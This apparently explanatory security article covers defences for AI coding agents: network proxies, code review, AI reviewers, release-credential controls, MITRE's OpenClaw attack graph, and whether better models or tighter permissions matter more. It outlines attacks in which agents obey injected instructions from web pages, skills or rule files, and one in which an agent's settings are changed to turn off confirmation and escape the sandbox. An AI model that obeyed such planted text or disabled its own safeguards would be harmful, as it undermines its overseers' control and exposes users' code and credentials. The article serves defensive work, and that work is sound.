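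The proxy can also enforce the list of permitted network addresses. For a coding agent, the most practical list may contain only the company's own copy of the package registry. The company can then check packages before the agent installs them, and the agent doesn't need the open internet. However, developers have to wait when they need a package that nobody has checked.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has also released an open-source sandbox that security teams can audit. They can check whether any of the agent's tools run outside the sandbox, as Claude Code Action's file-reading tool once did.

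### What gets merged

None of the seven agent mitigations covers reviewing the code an agent has written. Human approval (M0029) applies if the agent merges the change itself, but not if it only proposes the change, because its work ends before the review begins.

Ordinary review works best on changes that people can read. Lock files, build settings and rules files need separate checks, such as an automatic comparison of download addresses, because a small change to one of them can determine what code runs. The code host can also require a particular maintainer's approval for changes to the build pipeline, whether a person or a tool wrote them.

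AI reviewers can read everything, including the files that people skip. A Deloitte executive said that Opus 5.5 found 72% of known bugs in the firm's code reviews at its lowest effort setting, compared with 56% for Opus 5 at high effort. This is a customer's account from the product launch, and nothing in the article indicates that anyone had planted the bugs. Attackers can also write instructions to the reviewer, as the GitInject tests with rules files showed. A reviewing agent should therefore take its rules from the main branch and treat everything in the proposed change as untrusted, including another agent's description of it.

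Release credentials need separate protection. If only a separate release job can publish a new version, and a person has to approve each release, a bad merge doesn't immediately reach customers. These approvals would take a lot of time in projects that release several times a day.

### Techniques that many attacks share

Defenders can use MITRE's OpenClaw investigation to decide which stage to protect first. MITRE examined four cases from 25 January to 3 February 2026 and drew the attacks as a graph, with each technique as a point on one or more paths. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the points that attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques". A defence at one of these points interrupts several attacks, including some that start in different ways.

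The four cases began with an exposed control panel, a poisoned skill, a malicious link and a web page containing instructions. The techniques they most often shared were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Tighter control over tools would have limited most of these attacks, while blocking web pages would have helped against only some of them.

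In the malicious link case, the attacker could change OpenClaw's settings to switch off user confirmation and then run commands outside the sandbox. This single change removed two seemingly separate defences. The harness should therefore keep such settings outside the project and prevent the agent from changing them.

MITRE listed no mitigation for configuration changes at the time. Like prompt injection, they are common but not easy to stop. Tool invocation is a better step to defend first, because every tool call passes through the harness, which can refuse it.

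Four cases are a small basis for setting priorities. All four concern one product, and researchers carried out the attacks, so the graph shows what they found within ten days rather than what criminals do most often. MITRE suggests using a technique's maturity as a rough guide to its likelihood, but this guide has the same weaknesses as the maturity labels themselves. A team that uses coding agents can draw its own graph, starting from the issues, files and tools its agents read. Any point shared by every path to the release credentials deserves attention, even if no ATLAS case study mentions it.

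### Better models or tighter limits

Anthropic's results are a serious argument for relying on better models. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the newer model resists injection better still and is much less likely than recent models to go beyond the limits it is given. A model update also protects people who never change their settings.

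A better model can also prevent harm that permissions can't. An agent that is allowed to write code can also write harmful code, and a permission check can't distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate feature. If the attacker's goal falls within the agent's normal job, only the model's judgement and later review can stop the attack.

The argument for limiting a coding assistant's access assumes that some attack will eventually succeed. OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A model's success rate is estimated from particular attacks and can change with a new model or a new kind of attack. But planted text can't give a token access to a repository it isn't permitted to open, and the team can check the token's permissions without guessing what attackers will write.

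Limits also help when the model plays no part in the attack, as with the Amazon Q settings flaw and most of Miasma's triggers. Credentials with narrow permissions would have reduced the damage in these cases.

Vectra AI goes further, saying that none of the agent incidents it reviewed came from a model being wrong and that almost all came from a tool's boundaries or the scope of a credential. Vectra sells security products, and its conclusion depends partly on how one describes an incident. In the attack on Cline that Khan described, the model followed a stranger's instruction, and the project's credentials could publish more than they needed to. Changing either the model's behaviour or the credentials' scope could have prevented the harm.

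The strongest objection to limits on an agent is that people loosen them. Developers have a reason to switch off a sandbox that breaks the build or an approval prompt that appears every minute. Limits are easier to keep for an agent with a narrow job, such as labelling issues, because it doesn't need a terminal or a publishing token. A local agent that works on a whole project needs far more access, so its user depends more on the quality of the model and on whoever reviews the code.
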